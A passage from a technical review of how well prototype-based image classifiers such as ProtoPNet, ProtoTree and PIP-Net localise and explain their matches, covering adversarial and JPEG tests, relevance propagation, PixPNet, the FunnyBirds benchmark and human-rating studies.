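When ProtoPNet matches a cardinal's crest with a prototype, it computes a high similarity at one cell of a 7 by 7 grid. To show the user this match, ProtoPNet enlarges the similarity map to the size of the photograph by smooth interpolation and draws a box around the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. ProtoTree sets every cell except the best match to zero before enlarging the map. In both cases the box shows where the cell sits in the grid, which isn't necessarily the part of the photograph that produced the high similarity.

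*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* describes two ways the box around a highlighted part can be wrong. The box may be too small. In most of the backbones used in earlier prototype networks, a feature-map cell's average receptive field is the whole image, and even the smallest, VGG-19's, covers about 70% of it. The box may also be in the wrong place. Swapping the rows and columns of ProtoPNet's last feature map would not change the prediction, because ProtoPNet uses only the highest similarity for each prototype, wherever it occurs. But the swap would move a box from the top right of the photograph to the bottom left.

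Ordinary CNNs roughly preserve the layout of the image, and a cell's effective receptive field is much smaller than its theoretical one. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how badly the boxes mislead people.

### Noise and compression

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that people can understand a prototype explanation only if the patches the network scores as similar are the same ones that look similar to people. They designed one experiment to find patches that score as similar but look different to people, and another to find the reverse.

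In the first, they took a photograph that ProtoPNet classified correctly and a prototype that it had matched in a sensible place, such as a head prototype matched to the bird's head. They then searched for noise $\delta$ that would move the match elsewhere, for example to the stomach. With $S$ for the original cells, $T$ for the target cells and $g$ for the prototype's similarity map, they maximised:

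$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j)\in T} g_{ij}(x+\delta)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S} g_{ij}(x+\delta),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\frac{8}{255}$$

Under this limit, no colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to see. In one of their examples, the head prototype matched the stomach more strongly after the change than it had matched the head before. The predicted species stayed correct because they kept only photographs for which it did.

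To measure how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes elsewhere. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. The count is lenient, because moving one of the five prototypes was enough and the new place didn't have to be the stomach. Adversarial training, which adds similar noise to the training images, reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. But it also sharply reduced accuracy on clean photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% with the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the ResNet-34.

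The second experiment used JPEG compression. Hoffmann and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the 200 species in CUB, compressed their training photographs to 20% quality, and trained ProtoPNets on the mix of compressed and uncompressed photographs. Such a mix could occur by accident if the photographs of different classes came from different sources. The team then took test photographs of the compressed species, found the prototype that best matched the compressed version of each, and measured that prototype's similarity to the uncompressed version. The two versions look almost identical to people, but in the examples shown, the similarity dropped sharply and different prototypes matched best.

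Hoffmann and colleagues illustrate these drops with selected photographs and don't give an average. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence. The three networks were right 80% to 82% of the time on test photographs compressed like the training set, but only 45% to 50% of the time on the uncompressed originals. The networks had evidently learned to use compression as a clue to the species. A user would have seen a box around a wing or a head, with no sign that the compression mattered.

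Compressing a random half of the training images made the similarities much steadier but didn't completely fix the problem. The resulting networks were 76% to 78% accurate on uncompressed photographs, close to the accuracy of networks trained normally.

### Prototypical Relevance Propagation

If enlarging the similarity map is the problem, one remedy is to trace each match back through the network to the pixels. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, introduced Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) for this purpose. It starts with a prototype's similarity score and assigns all of it to the winning cell. It then divides the score among the cell's channels, giving the most to those in which the patch and the prototype agree most closely. With $d_c$ for the squared difference in channel $c$ and a small constant $\varepsilon$, the share is:

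$$\frac{1/(d_c+\varepsilon)}{\sum_k 1/(d_k+\varepsilon)}$$

Suppose the similarity is 4 and there are only two channels, with squared differences of 0.01 and 0.04. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the first channel gets a relevance of 3.2 and the second 0.8. PRP then passes the relevance back one layer at a time, in proportion to what each earlier unit contributed, much as Qiu and colleagues' method does for class scores. Like guided backpropagation, it ignores negative contributions in the convolutional layers, so the sharpness of a PRP map isn't evidence in its favour.

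Gautam and colleagues tested PRP on networks with a known flaw. They took photographs of traffic signs in five classes and added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training set. The resulting ProtoPNet recognised 100% of stop signs with the square and only 6.5% of those without it. None of its ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, but two seemed to include part of it.

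Removing those two prototypes reduced accuracy on stop signs with the square to 21.6%. When Gautam and colleagues then refitted the last layer using the remaining eight, accuracy with the square rose to 88.8%, while accuracy without it stayed at 38.2%. The other prototypes must also have contained information about the square, although their heatmaps pointed elsewhere.

In a second network, only half of the training stop signs had the square. ProtoPNet's heatmaps suggested that two prototypes had learned the square, but removing them had no effect on accuracy for signs with it. The PRP maps put relevance on the square for all ten prototypes, to varying degrees. One of the main practical claims for prototype networks is that a user can find a bad prototype and delete it. Deletion failed in these networks because the backbone had spread information about the square across many prototypes. Gautam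 and colleagues propose cleaning the training data instead. They clustered the training images by their PRP maps, and one clustering method separated stop signs with and without the square perfectly when half of them had it, and with 97% accuracy when a fifth did.

PRP also helped identify a flaw that was already in the data. Between 15% and 20% of the horse photographs in Pascal VOC 2007 have a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, ProtoPNet's heatmap covered a lower corner of the picture that contained both grass and the watermark, while the PRP map showed that the lettering was relevant.

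### Blacking out the highlighted pixels

These cases are convincing, but they come from a few networks with strong artefacts. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) used ordinary images of birds and cars to compare the enlarged maps, PRP, and SmoothGrad multiplied by the input. Each method was applied to both ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

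Their test is a version of the deletion metric that measures a prototype's similarity instead of a class probability. They blacked out the pixels that a method ranked highest, in steps of 0.1% of the image, and recorded how much of the similarity remained at the original cell. They stopped at 2% so that the photographs wouldn't become too strange. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a shorter paper by the same group, adds a random map as a baseline. The table shows the average share of the similarity that remained for patches of test images, where lower is better.

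| Model and images | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG-19), cropped birds | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), full bird photographs | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

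The enlarged map came last among the three real methods every time, and for ProtoTree it was barely better than random. The gap is smaller for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because cropping makes the bird fill the picture, so even a badly placed box is likely to cover some of it. Deletion tests tend to favour maps of scattered pixels over solid regions, as the scores of other pixel-level methods showed, so they may somewhat exaggerate the advantage of PRP and SmoothGrad. This bias can't explain why ProtoTree's own maps did little better than random.

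Xu-Darme and colleagues also checked whether the highlighted pixels lay on the bird. They took the top 2% of pixels and counted a patch as background if less than 5% of those pixels fell within the bird's outline. For ProtoTree, 51.9% of test patches counted as background with enlarged maps, 14.5% with SmoothGrad and 0.5% with PRP. For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50, the choice of method made little difference: 8.8% with enlarged maps, 6.1% with SmoothGrad and 8.0% with PRP.

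An enlarged map can therefore make a network seem biased when it isn't. This may have happened with Nauta and colleagues' ProtoTree, in which a green leaf appeared to separate the gray catbird from the black tern, because their picture of the prototype came from the same kind of enlargement. The bias could also have been real, as they thought. The watermark and sticky-note cases show the opposite error, where coarse maps hide a real bias.

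The deletion curves also indicate how much of the image a match depends on. For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50, blacking out less than 2% of the image, in the order PRP ranked it, removed more than 80% of a prototype's similarity to its own source image. In area, 2% is about a 32-pixel square. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with a VGG-19, the same drop required blacking out about 7%. These areas are far smaller than the theoretical receptive fields, so the network does seem to use something like a part, but the enlarged map often puts that part in the wrong place.

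PRP takes about 1.4 times as long as SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies. It also needs special rules for each kind of backbone, and the published code supports only ResNets. PRP doesn't always do better than the enlarged map, either. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* compared them with a test, also used by Gautam and colleagues, that starts from a random image and restores the most relevant pixels first. PRP recovered the similarity faster than the enlarged map with a shortened ResNet-18, but more slowly with a shortened ResNet-50.

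### Changing only what lies outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested the boxes directly. For each CUB test photograph, they found the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged map. They then used gradient steps to alter only the pixels outside the box, aiming to reduce this similarity as much as possible. If the box contained everything the match depended on, the similarity couldn't change.

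They report three measures, averaged over the test photographs, along with the loss of accuracy:

- **Location change** is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, where overlap means their intersection divided by their union. Two boxes of equal size that share half their area have an overlap of 1/3 and a location change of 67%.
- **Activation change** is the relative fall in the prototype's highest similarity. A fall from 4 to 3 counts as 25%.
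- **Rank change** is the number of prototypes from other classes that overtake the original one.

The table gives results for four models with a ResNet-34 backbone, before and after the repair described below. It lists accuracy on the original and the altered photographs.

| Model | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4, then 68.2 |
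| ProtoPNet, repaired | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5, then 74.0 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5, then 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, repaired | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9, then 78.0 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8, then 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2, then 77.4 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6, then 75.8 |
| TesNet, repaired | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6, then 81.5 |

Every model depended on pixels outside the box. ProtoPNet had the largest changes in activation and rank, ProtoPool the largest change in location, and TesNet the smallest changes overall. With a VGG-16, which has a narrower receptive field, ProtoPNet's activation change was only 7.0% and its rank change 1.2. This supports the idea that wide receptive fields cause the dependence on outside pixels.

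Sacha and colleagues retrained TesNet without its special loss terms to find out why it did so well. The results hardly changed, so the researchers suggest that TesNet's similarity function is responsible. If so, the activation figures aren't fully comparable between models. ProtoPNet's logarithm is very steep for close matches, so increasing the squared distance from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the similarity by 15%. A model with a flatter function could depend on the surroundings just as much but show a smaller fall in activation.

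The repair has two components, an alignment loss and masking augmentation. The alignment loss requires a second pass through the network, with everything outside the prototype's highlighted region masked, and penalises any difference between the similarity maps from the two passes. This increases training time by about 40%. Masking augmentation adds almost no training time. In half of the training images, it covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise, or adds noise to them.

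Masking augmentation accounted for much of the improvement. On its own, it reduced ProtoPNet's activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and its rank change from 13.5 to 1.8, and it raised accuracy to 78.6%. The repaired TesNet in the table used no alignment loss. A heavy alignment loss can reduce accuracy, and ProtoTree's fell to 72.4% at the highest setting. Neither masking augmentation nor the alignment loss helped ProtoPool much.

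### PixPNet: making the box exact

Alignment training reduces a network's dependence on the rest of the image but does not guarantee that the rest has no influence. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* proposes PixPNet, which provides a guarantee by restricting the receptive field, as BagNet does. PixPNet cuts a standard backbone off at an earlier layer and calculates exactly which pixels can influence each cell. The box around a match is the best-matching cell's receptive field. To draw a heatmap, PixPNet paints each cell's similarity over its whole receptive field and keeps the highest value where fields overlap.

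The next table shows the trade-off on uncropped photographs from CUB. The last two columns, from the test that restores pixels to a random image, give the percentage of pixels needed to recover the prototype's original similarity with PixPNet's exact map and with the old enlarged map.

| Backbone, cut off at | Average receptive field (% of image) | Accuracy (%) | Pixels needed, exact map (%) | Pixels needed, enlarged map (%) |
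|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7 | 75.3 | 13.0 | 84.1 |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7 | 76.4 | 7.0 | 35.5 |
| VGG-13, fifth pooling layer | 33.5 | 78.1 | 29.5 | 99.2 |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5 | 79.8 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4 | 80.1 | 43.4 | 92.9 |

A version whose cells had receptive fields covering the whole image reached 81.8% accuracy, so reducing the field to about a tenth of the image lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. That area is a square about 70 pixels wide, which might hold a bird's head. The more accurate VGG-16 version needs a field covering half of the image, which can hardly be called a part.

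Even the version with the smallest field in the table is about as accurate as the best single ProtoPNet on uncropped photographs (75.7%). This may be partly because PixPNet also uses cosine similarity and simply adds up the ten similarities for each class. According to the paper, the published code for ProtoPNet and its successors used test-set accuracy to guide training, while PixPNet used separate validation images. So the older accuracies may be slightly too high.

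PixPNet's boxes contain everything that a match could have depended on, but if a box holds a crest, an eye and a bill, the user still doesn't know which of them produced the match. The method also can't be applied to ordinary vision transformers such as the one in DisParQ (2026), because attention lets information from the whole image reach every square.

### FunnyBirds: removing one part at a time

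Several of the tests so far alter images in ways that don't occur in photographs, such as adding optimised noise or blacking out pixels. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this by using a dataset of synthetic birds whose parts can be removed. Each bird is a computer-generated 3D model with a neutral body and five parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 6 pairs of wings, 4 pairs of feet and 9 tails. These allow 2,592 combinations, 50 of which serve as the species. The lighting, viewpoint and background objects vary at random. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, and a human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

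Hesse and colleagues can render the same scene without the beak, so they can measure how much the class score depends on the beak. A bird without a beak would normally differ from the training images as much as a photograph with a grey square does. They therefore removed random parts from half of the training images. If several species matched the remaining parts, they counted each of those species as correct, with equal probability.

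To compare different kinds of explanation, they convert each one into a score for every part. For a heatmap, the score is the sum of the values within the part's outline. For ProtoPNet, each prototype's similarity is multiplied by its weight for the class and counts for the parts inside its box. They then calculate three main scores between 0 and 1:

- **Completeness** measures whether the explanation picks out the right set of parts. The prediction should stay the same if only the highlighted parts remain, and change if they are removed. The highlighted parts should also include enough to identify the species. An explanation could pass these checks by highlighting the whole bird, so half of the score depends on leaving out parts and background objects that barely affect the network.
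- **Correctness** compares the order of importance in the explanation with the true order, given by how far the class score falls when each part is removed. It is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\rho$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation, so an unrelated order scores 0.5. Swapping the two most important of the five parts gives $\rho=0.9$ and a score of 0.95.
- **Contrastivity** uses two other species that each share two different parts with the bird in the picture. The explanation for each species should give more weight to the parts which that species shares. Guessing would score about 0.5.

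Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. These are some of the results:

| Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients on ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
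| Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| RISE on ResNet-50 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50) | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

BagNet ranked first, as expected, since it adds up the scores of small patches. The B-cos network's mean was only 0.01 above that of integrated gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50, about as much as the means varied when Hesse and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50. The B-cos network had a clearer advantage in correctness. Grad-CAM did very well on VGG-16 and much worse on ResNet-50, so a ranking from one backbone may not hold for another.

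No method ordered the parts very well. Even BagNet's correctness of 0.76 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.52, although its heatmap adds up exactly to the class score. A likely reason is that removing a wing takes away its evidence but also exposes the body or background behind it, which adds evidence that wasn't in the original heatmap.

ProtoPNet's correctness score was 0.24, below the roughly 0.5 expected from randomly placed boxes. Its score means a rank correlation of −0.52, so the parts that its boxes marked as important tended to matter less to the network. Hesse and colleagues blame bad localisation and similarities that don't make sense to people, but these can't fully explain a score worse than chance. The conversion from boxes to part scores may have contributed. Hesse and colleagues also warn that different types of explanation should be compared with caution. The low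 score applies to the boxes and not to the prototypes themselves, since nobody repeated the test with PRP maps.

In a separate check of the boxes, only 510 of 1,000 matches had at least one part in common between the test image patch and the prototype patch. The test patch touched no part of the bird in 26.3% of cases and covered four or five parts in 18.5%. Patches with no part in common can hardly help a user understand why the network rates them as similar.

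The synthetic birds are much easier to recognise than real ones, and every network in the study got at least 94% of them right. Removing one part at a time can also underestimate a part's importance when parts carry redundant evidence. If the tail and the beak each identify the species, removing either may barely change the score, even though the network uses both. The completeness checks partly make up for this by removing several parts together.

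### Are adversarial changes a fair test?

Hoffmann and colleagues concede that their noise result is not very surprising, since small perturbations can mislead almost any CNN. The explanation was also arguably accurate, because ProtoPNet did compute a high similarity between the head prototype and the cell over the stomach in the altered photograph, and the box reflected that. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network's measure of similarity differs from ours, but it doesn't show that the explanation misrepresented the computation.

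Sacha and colleagues' benchmark tests the narrower claim that a match depends only on the pixels inside the box. Adversarial changes seem fair here because, if the claim were true, no change outside the box could have any effect, however carefully chosen. A single drop in similarity after such a change is enough to refute the claim.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because it measures how sensitive the similarity is to the pixels outside the box, not how much they contribute to it. Suppose there are 45,000 such pixels, each affecting the similarity with a weight of only 0.001. An adversary who changes every pixel by 0.03 in the most harmful direction lowers the similarity by $45{,}000\times0.001\times0.03=1.35$. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically shifting it by about 0.006. A network could therefore look badly misaligned in the benchmark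 even if the surroundings hardly matter in ordinary photographs. A control with random changes would help distinguish this case from one in which the surroundings do matter.

The permitted changes were also large. Sacha and colleagues set the limit at 0.4 without stating the pixel scale. If colours run from 0 to 1, this is almost 13 times the limit Hoffmann and colleagues used, and people would easily notice changes of that size. On the normalised scale that most ImageNet networks use, the limit would still be about three times theirs.

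The evidence against ProtoPNet's boxes doesn't depend on this dispute, because the JPEG experiment, the yellow squares, the blacked-out pixels and the synthetic birds don't use optimised noise. The ranking of TesNet above ProtoPool comes only from the adversarial benchmark, so I would give it less weight.

Zhang and McMillan's check of the internal channels behind a prediction suggests a more informative test for prototypes. Researchers could compare the channels behind a match that noise has moved to the stomach with those behind a genuine match to a head. If the channels differed, the noise would have produced a high similarity in a new way, and researchers would learn little from the result about how the network matches heads in ordinary photographs.

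## Do the learned parts match the parts people recognise?

Comparing learned parts with the parts people recognise raises three separate questions: whether people can recognise a learned part, whether its match looks similar to them, and whether they would have used the same evidence. A network can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a prototype network matches a cardinal's head with a patch from a training photograph, and the highlighted pixels really did produce the match. A person may still be unable to tell what the training patch shows. If it clearly shows a crest, the person may not think the two crests look alike. Even if the crests do look alike, a birdwatcher might have identified the bird by its black face instead.

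### Scores based on labelled body parts

CUB marks the positions of 15 body parts, so researchers can check automatically whether a prototype matches the same part in different photographs. Nauta and colleagues introduced a measure of this, called purity, with PIP-Net. They take the ten images that match a prototype best and place a 32-pixel square on each match. Purity is the highest fraction of squares that contain the centre of the same part. If eight contain the beak, six the crown and one a wing, the purity is 0.8.

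The consistency score of Huang and colleagues is a harder test because it uses every test photograph of the prototype's class, including those that match badly. For each photograph $x$, it centres a 72-pixel box on the peak of the enlarged similarity map and sets $o_i(x)$ to 1 if part $i$ lies inside the box and to 0 otherwise. It then averages over the set of photographs $\mathcal I$:

$$a_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal I}o_i(x)$$

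A prototype is consistent if $a_i$ is at least 0.8 for some part, and the score is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent. The table uses an invented network with four cardinal prototypes and ten test photographs, and shows how many of the ten boxes contained each part.

| Prototype | Beak | Crown | Wing | Tail | Highest $a_i$ | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | yes |
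| B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | no |
| C | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | yes |
| D | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | no |

Two of the four prototypes pass, so the consistency score is 50%. Prototype A passes, but its box usually contains both the beak and the crown, so the score can't show which one the network responded to. Prototype D usually marks the head but fails by one photograph.

Huang and colleagues measure stability by adding random noise to each photograph and checking whether the box still contains exactly the same parts. A box that stays on empty sky counts as perfectly stable, because it contains no parts with or without the noise.

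The next table combines published results for CUB. The purity figures are for networks with a ResNet backbone unless otherwise noted, and the other two columns are for ResNet-34.

| Model | Purity | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 0.13 | 10.0 | 21.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.44 | 15.1 | 53.8 |
| ProtoPool | 0.35 | 32.4 | 57.6 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | – | 39.9 | 57.0 |
| TesNet | – | 53.3 | 65.4 |
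| Huang and colleagues' own model | – | 70.6 | 72.1 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 0.63 | – | – |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.92 | – | – |

Most of ProtoPNet's prototypes fail the consistency test. Its score rises with other backbones, but to no more than 31.6%. The two measures also rank ProtoPNet and ProtoPool differently, which is possible because one uses the best ten matches and the other uses all the photographs of a class. Both depend on the position of the best-matching cell in the grid, so a low score can mean that a prototype mixes several parts, or only that its box is in the wrong place.

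PIP-Net's high purity depends heavily on the backbone and on class labels. After pretraining without labels, its purity was 0.29 with ResNet-50 and 0.61 with ConvNeXt-Tiny. Training with labels raised these scores to 0.63 and 0.92. When Pardyl and colleagues put PIP-Net on a frozen DINOv2, its purity was only 0.47, compared with 0.55 for DisParQ. The number of parts also matters. PDiscoFormer, which divides each bird into a fixed number of regions, scored 0.64 with four or eight parts and 0.40 with sixteen.

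People can sometimes recognise a prototype even when its purity is low. Nauta and colleagues point out that some prototypes represent a colour, such as anything bright blue, or something that isn't a bird part, such as tree leaves. People would recognise both easily.

In ProtoPNet, a prototype can match different parts in different images, partly because it can affect the scores of other classes. For example, chipping sparrows and field sparrows have almost the same wing, so training discourages a chipping sparrow prototype from matching the wing. When Huang and colleagues let each prototype affect only its own class's score, consistency on ResNet-34 rose from 52.9% to 67.5%. Training the deep feature map to keep the spatial layout of an earlier layer added another 3.1 points.

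They also report that more accurate prototype networks tend to have higher consistency and stability, and conclude that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. That holds for most of the models they compared, but not for every measure of interpretability. ProtoPool is 3.5 points more accurate on CUB than PIP-Net with a ResNet-50, but its purity is only slightly more than half of PIP-Net's.

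### ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on 22 measures

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) retrained these three models with the same ResNet-50 backbone and compared them on 22 measures, 13 of them new. They used CUB, Stanford Cars and two collections of animal photographs, and drew the prototypes with PRP instead of enlarged similarity maps.

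PIP-Net did best on most of the measures. Its prototypes activated at clearly different places in an image, and its matches moved least when the researchers changed brightness, contrast and hue and added noise, blur and compression. This stability is unsurprising, because PIP-Net's training includes similar changes. ProtoPNet's and ProtoPool's features overlapped much more. Schlinge and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these networks encode general shape and colour rather than separate parts. On CUB, ProtoPool's highlighted regions overlapped the background most.

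Consistency across body parts was low for all three models. Schlinge and colleagues found that they could often guess what a prototype meant from one image, but the nearest training patch then showed something else. This is probably the most useful finding for users of such models, because papers often illustrate a prototype with a single patch.

The low consistency scores are weaker evidence, because Schlinge and colleagues changed Huang's formula. They average a prototype's coverage over the body parts instead of taking the part it covers most often. If the average includes all 15 parts, a prototype that always marked only the beak would score 1/15. The models were also weaker than the originals. PIP-Net had a 7 by 7 grid instead of its usual 28 by 28 and reached 74.0% accuracy on CUB, 8 points below the published figure. Schlinge and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the models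 differently from the originals, and say they wanted to see whether the claimed advantages hold under worse conditions.

### Asking people directly

*On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) is the largest study of this kind with people. It compares seven methods on three datasets: CUB, Stanford Cars and a set of seven ImageNet groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. Six of the methods are prototype networks, including SPARROW, a variant of ProtoPNet with extra loss terms meant to make prototypes more coherent. The seventh is ACE, which clusters image segments using an already trained network.

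Davoodi and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers had to answer all seven practice questions correctly to take part, and two of every ten study questions were checks with known answers. Most questions asked workers to choose between two options instead of giving a rating, because people understand rating scales differently. This was one of the researchers' objections to the earlier HIVE study. They also outlined the most strongly activated region instead of drawing ProtoPNet's rectangle, which sometimes covered part of the bird even when the heatmap lay on the background.

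In the first experiment, workers chose the better of two prototypes from different methods. In a second version they could also answer "both" or "none", which shows how many prototypes they found acceptable. Davoodi and colleagues then repeated both versions with pairs, each showing a prototype beside the region it had matched in a new image, and workers chose the pair whose regions were more alike. In the last experiment, workers guessed which class the network had predicted. All figures are percentages.

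| Method | Prototype preferred | Prototype accepted | Match preferred | Match accepted | Decision guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73.26 | 95.18 | 71.88 | 42.98 | 92.86 |
| ProtoTree | 63.64 | 89.56 | 51.93 | 34.97 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 51.65 | 65.50 | 64.47 | 40.41 | 96.01 |
| ProtoPool | 47.41 | 61.11 | 48.25 | 31.71 | 48.77 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38.04 | 60.26 | 46.12 | 35.03 | 89.92 |
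| ACE | 37.64 | 53.25 | 22.63 | 30.56 | – |
| SPARROW | 38.69 | 51.79 | 43.89 | 36.74 | 85.40 |

Workers accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes and about two thirds of ProtoPNet's. They were asked to imagine someone pointing to the prototype's patch and saying that the image shows a bird, a car or a lion because of this part. A clear picture of a beak passes that test even if hundreds of species have similar beaks. The acceptance rates therefore measure whether a patch contains a relevant part of a bird, not whether that part distinguishes the species.

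ProtoTree did very well here despite having the lowest purity and consistency of any model. Both results can hold because workers judged one training patch per prototype, whereas the automatic scores measure whether the prototype matches the same part in other photographs. Across the five models included in both Huang's and Davoodi's studies, the rank correlation between consistency on ResNet-34 and the share of accepted prototypes is zero. Five models are too few to establish much, and the two studies used different backbones, but researchers shouldn't substitute one measure for the other.

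People accepted fewer than half of each method's matches. Even someone who understands a TesNet prototype will usually not see why the network rates a new photograph as similar to it. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that noise could produce such mismatches, but these matches came from ordinary photographs.

The ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that scores are generally low. TesNet leads ProtoPNet by only 2.6 points, with roughly 570 judgements for each, so the difference could easily be due to chance. SPARROW ranked sixth when workers had to choose one match and third when they could choose both or none.

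The acceptance rate may also depend on how people are asked. Workers accepted only 30.56% of ACE's pairs, but in Ghorbani and colleagues' test, people picked out the image that didn't belong to an ACE concept 99% of the time. That test showed several examples of the concept together, which makes it much easier to see what they have in common. Showing ten patches per prototype, as PIP-Net does, might also lead people to accept more matches.

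Davoodi and colleagues also describe a TesNet that reached about 88% accuracy on the seven ImageNet groups with only one prototype per group, although its matches looked very different from the prototypes. Classification doesn't require a close match. If the nearest patch in a fox photograph has a squared distance of 5 from the fox prototype and 9 from the wolf prototype, the network correctly classifies the image as a fox, even though neither prototype resembles the photograph. Using fewer prototypes shortens an explanation but can make its comparisons less convincing.

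**Guessing the decision.** The 96.01% for ProtoPNet may overstate how well people understand its decisions, because they could guess the class by counting numbers. Each explanation listed the ten most activated prototypes from strongest to weakest, with a relative confidence and a class number for each. If the class numbers were 17, 17, 42, 17, 17, 8, 17, 17, 42 and 17, anyone could answer "17" without looking at the pictures. The instructions also told workers that the frequency of a class's prototypes mattered. Davoodi and colleagues used numbers to stop people from relying on what they knew about birds. ProtoPNet does add up its matches by class, so the task tests whether people can follow that final sum. A control group that saw the numbers without the pictures would have shown how much the pictures contributed.

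The selection of cases also made the task easier. Davoodi and colleagues kept only images for which the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. This makes the question fair, but it excludes the decisions that ten prototypes can't explain. Only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on CUB stayed the same with ten prototypes, and only 39% did with 100 of its 202. Even on the cases that were kept, workers correctly guessed fewer than half of ProtoPool's decisions. Its prototypes belong to several classes, so each came with three class numbers and workers had 30 to consider. Sharing prototypes between classes makes the model smaller but seems to make a single decision much harder to follow.

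### Maps of what people use

Part labels record where a bird's beak is but not whether people need it to recognise the bird. Drew Linsley and colleagues collected data on this with ClickMe, an online game. Players paint over the parts of an object they consider important for recognising it, while a neural network tries to name the object from those parts alone. Combining the parts painted by many players gives a human importance map.

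*Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Fel et al., 2022) compared human importance maps with gradient maps from 84 networks trained on ImageNet. It found a trade-off, with the most accurate recent networks agreeing less with people. The researchers then added a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the network's map and the human one. Networks trained this way agreed more with people and were more accurate.

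The gain in accuracy suggests that the human maps contain useful information about where to look, but it is harder to say how much the networks' reasoning changed. Gradient maps measure sensitivity rather than contribution. When a network is trained to produce maps like a person's, the resemblance isn't independent evidence of how the network works. Both kinds of map also show only locations, so a person and a network could use the same region for different reasons.

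### Letting users correct the prototypes

ProtoPDebug was an early tool for correcting prototypes that mix two parts or show only background. Users look at a prototype's matches in a few images and decide whether to keep or forget it. The network then trains again with extra loss terms that encode their choices. This takes users much less work than marking irrelevant pixels in every image, but each round requires more training, which isn't guaranteed to produce the change they asked for.

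*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents YoursProtoP, a method that lets users split a mixed prototype in a trained PIP-Net. It looks for prototypes whose best-matching patches form at least two groups with dissimilar features. The user then labels each patch as concept A, concept B or something else. YoursProtoP copies the filter that computes the prototype and trains one copy on A and the other on B, while the rest of the network stays fixed. Finally, it refits the weights that connect the two new prototypes to the classes. In one example from CUB, it split a prototype that matched both heads and wings into one for heads and one for wings.

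Fifty-four people tried this, 18 on each of three datasets, with the ten most mixed prototypes from each.

| Dataset | Judged inconsistent before (%) | Judged more consistent after (%) | Agreement between users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 91.7 | 88.3 | 89 |
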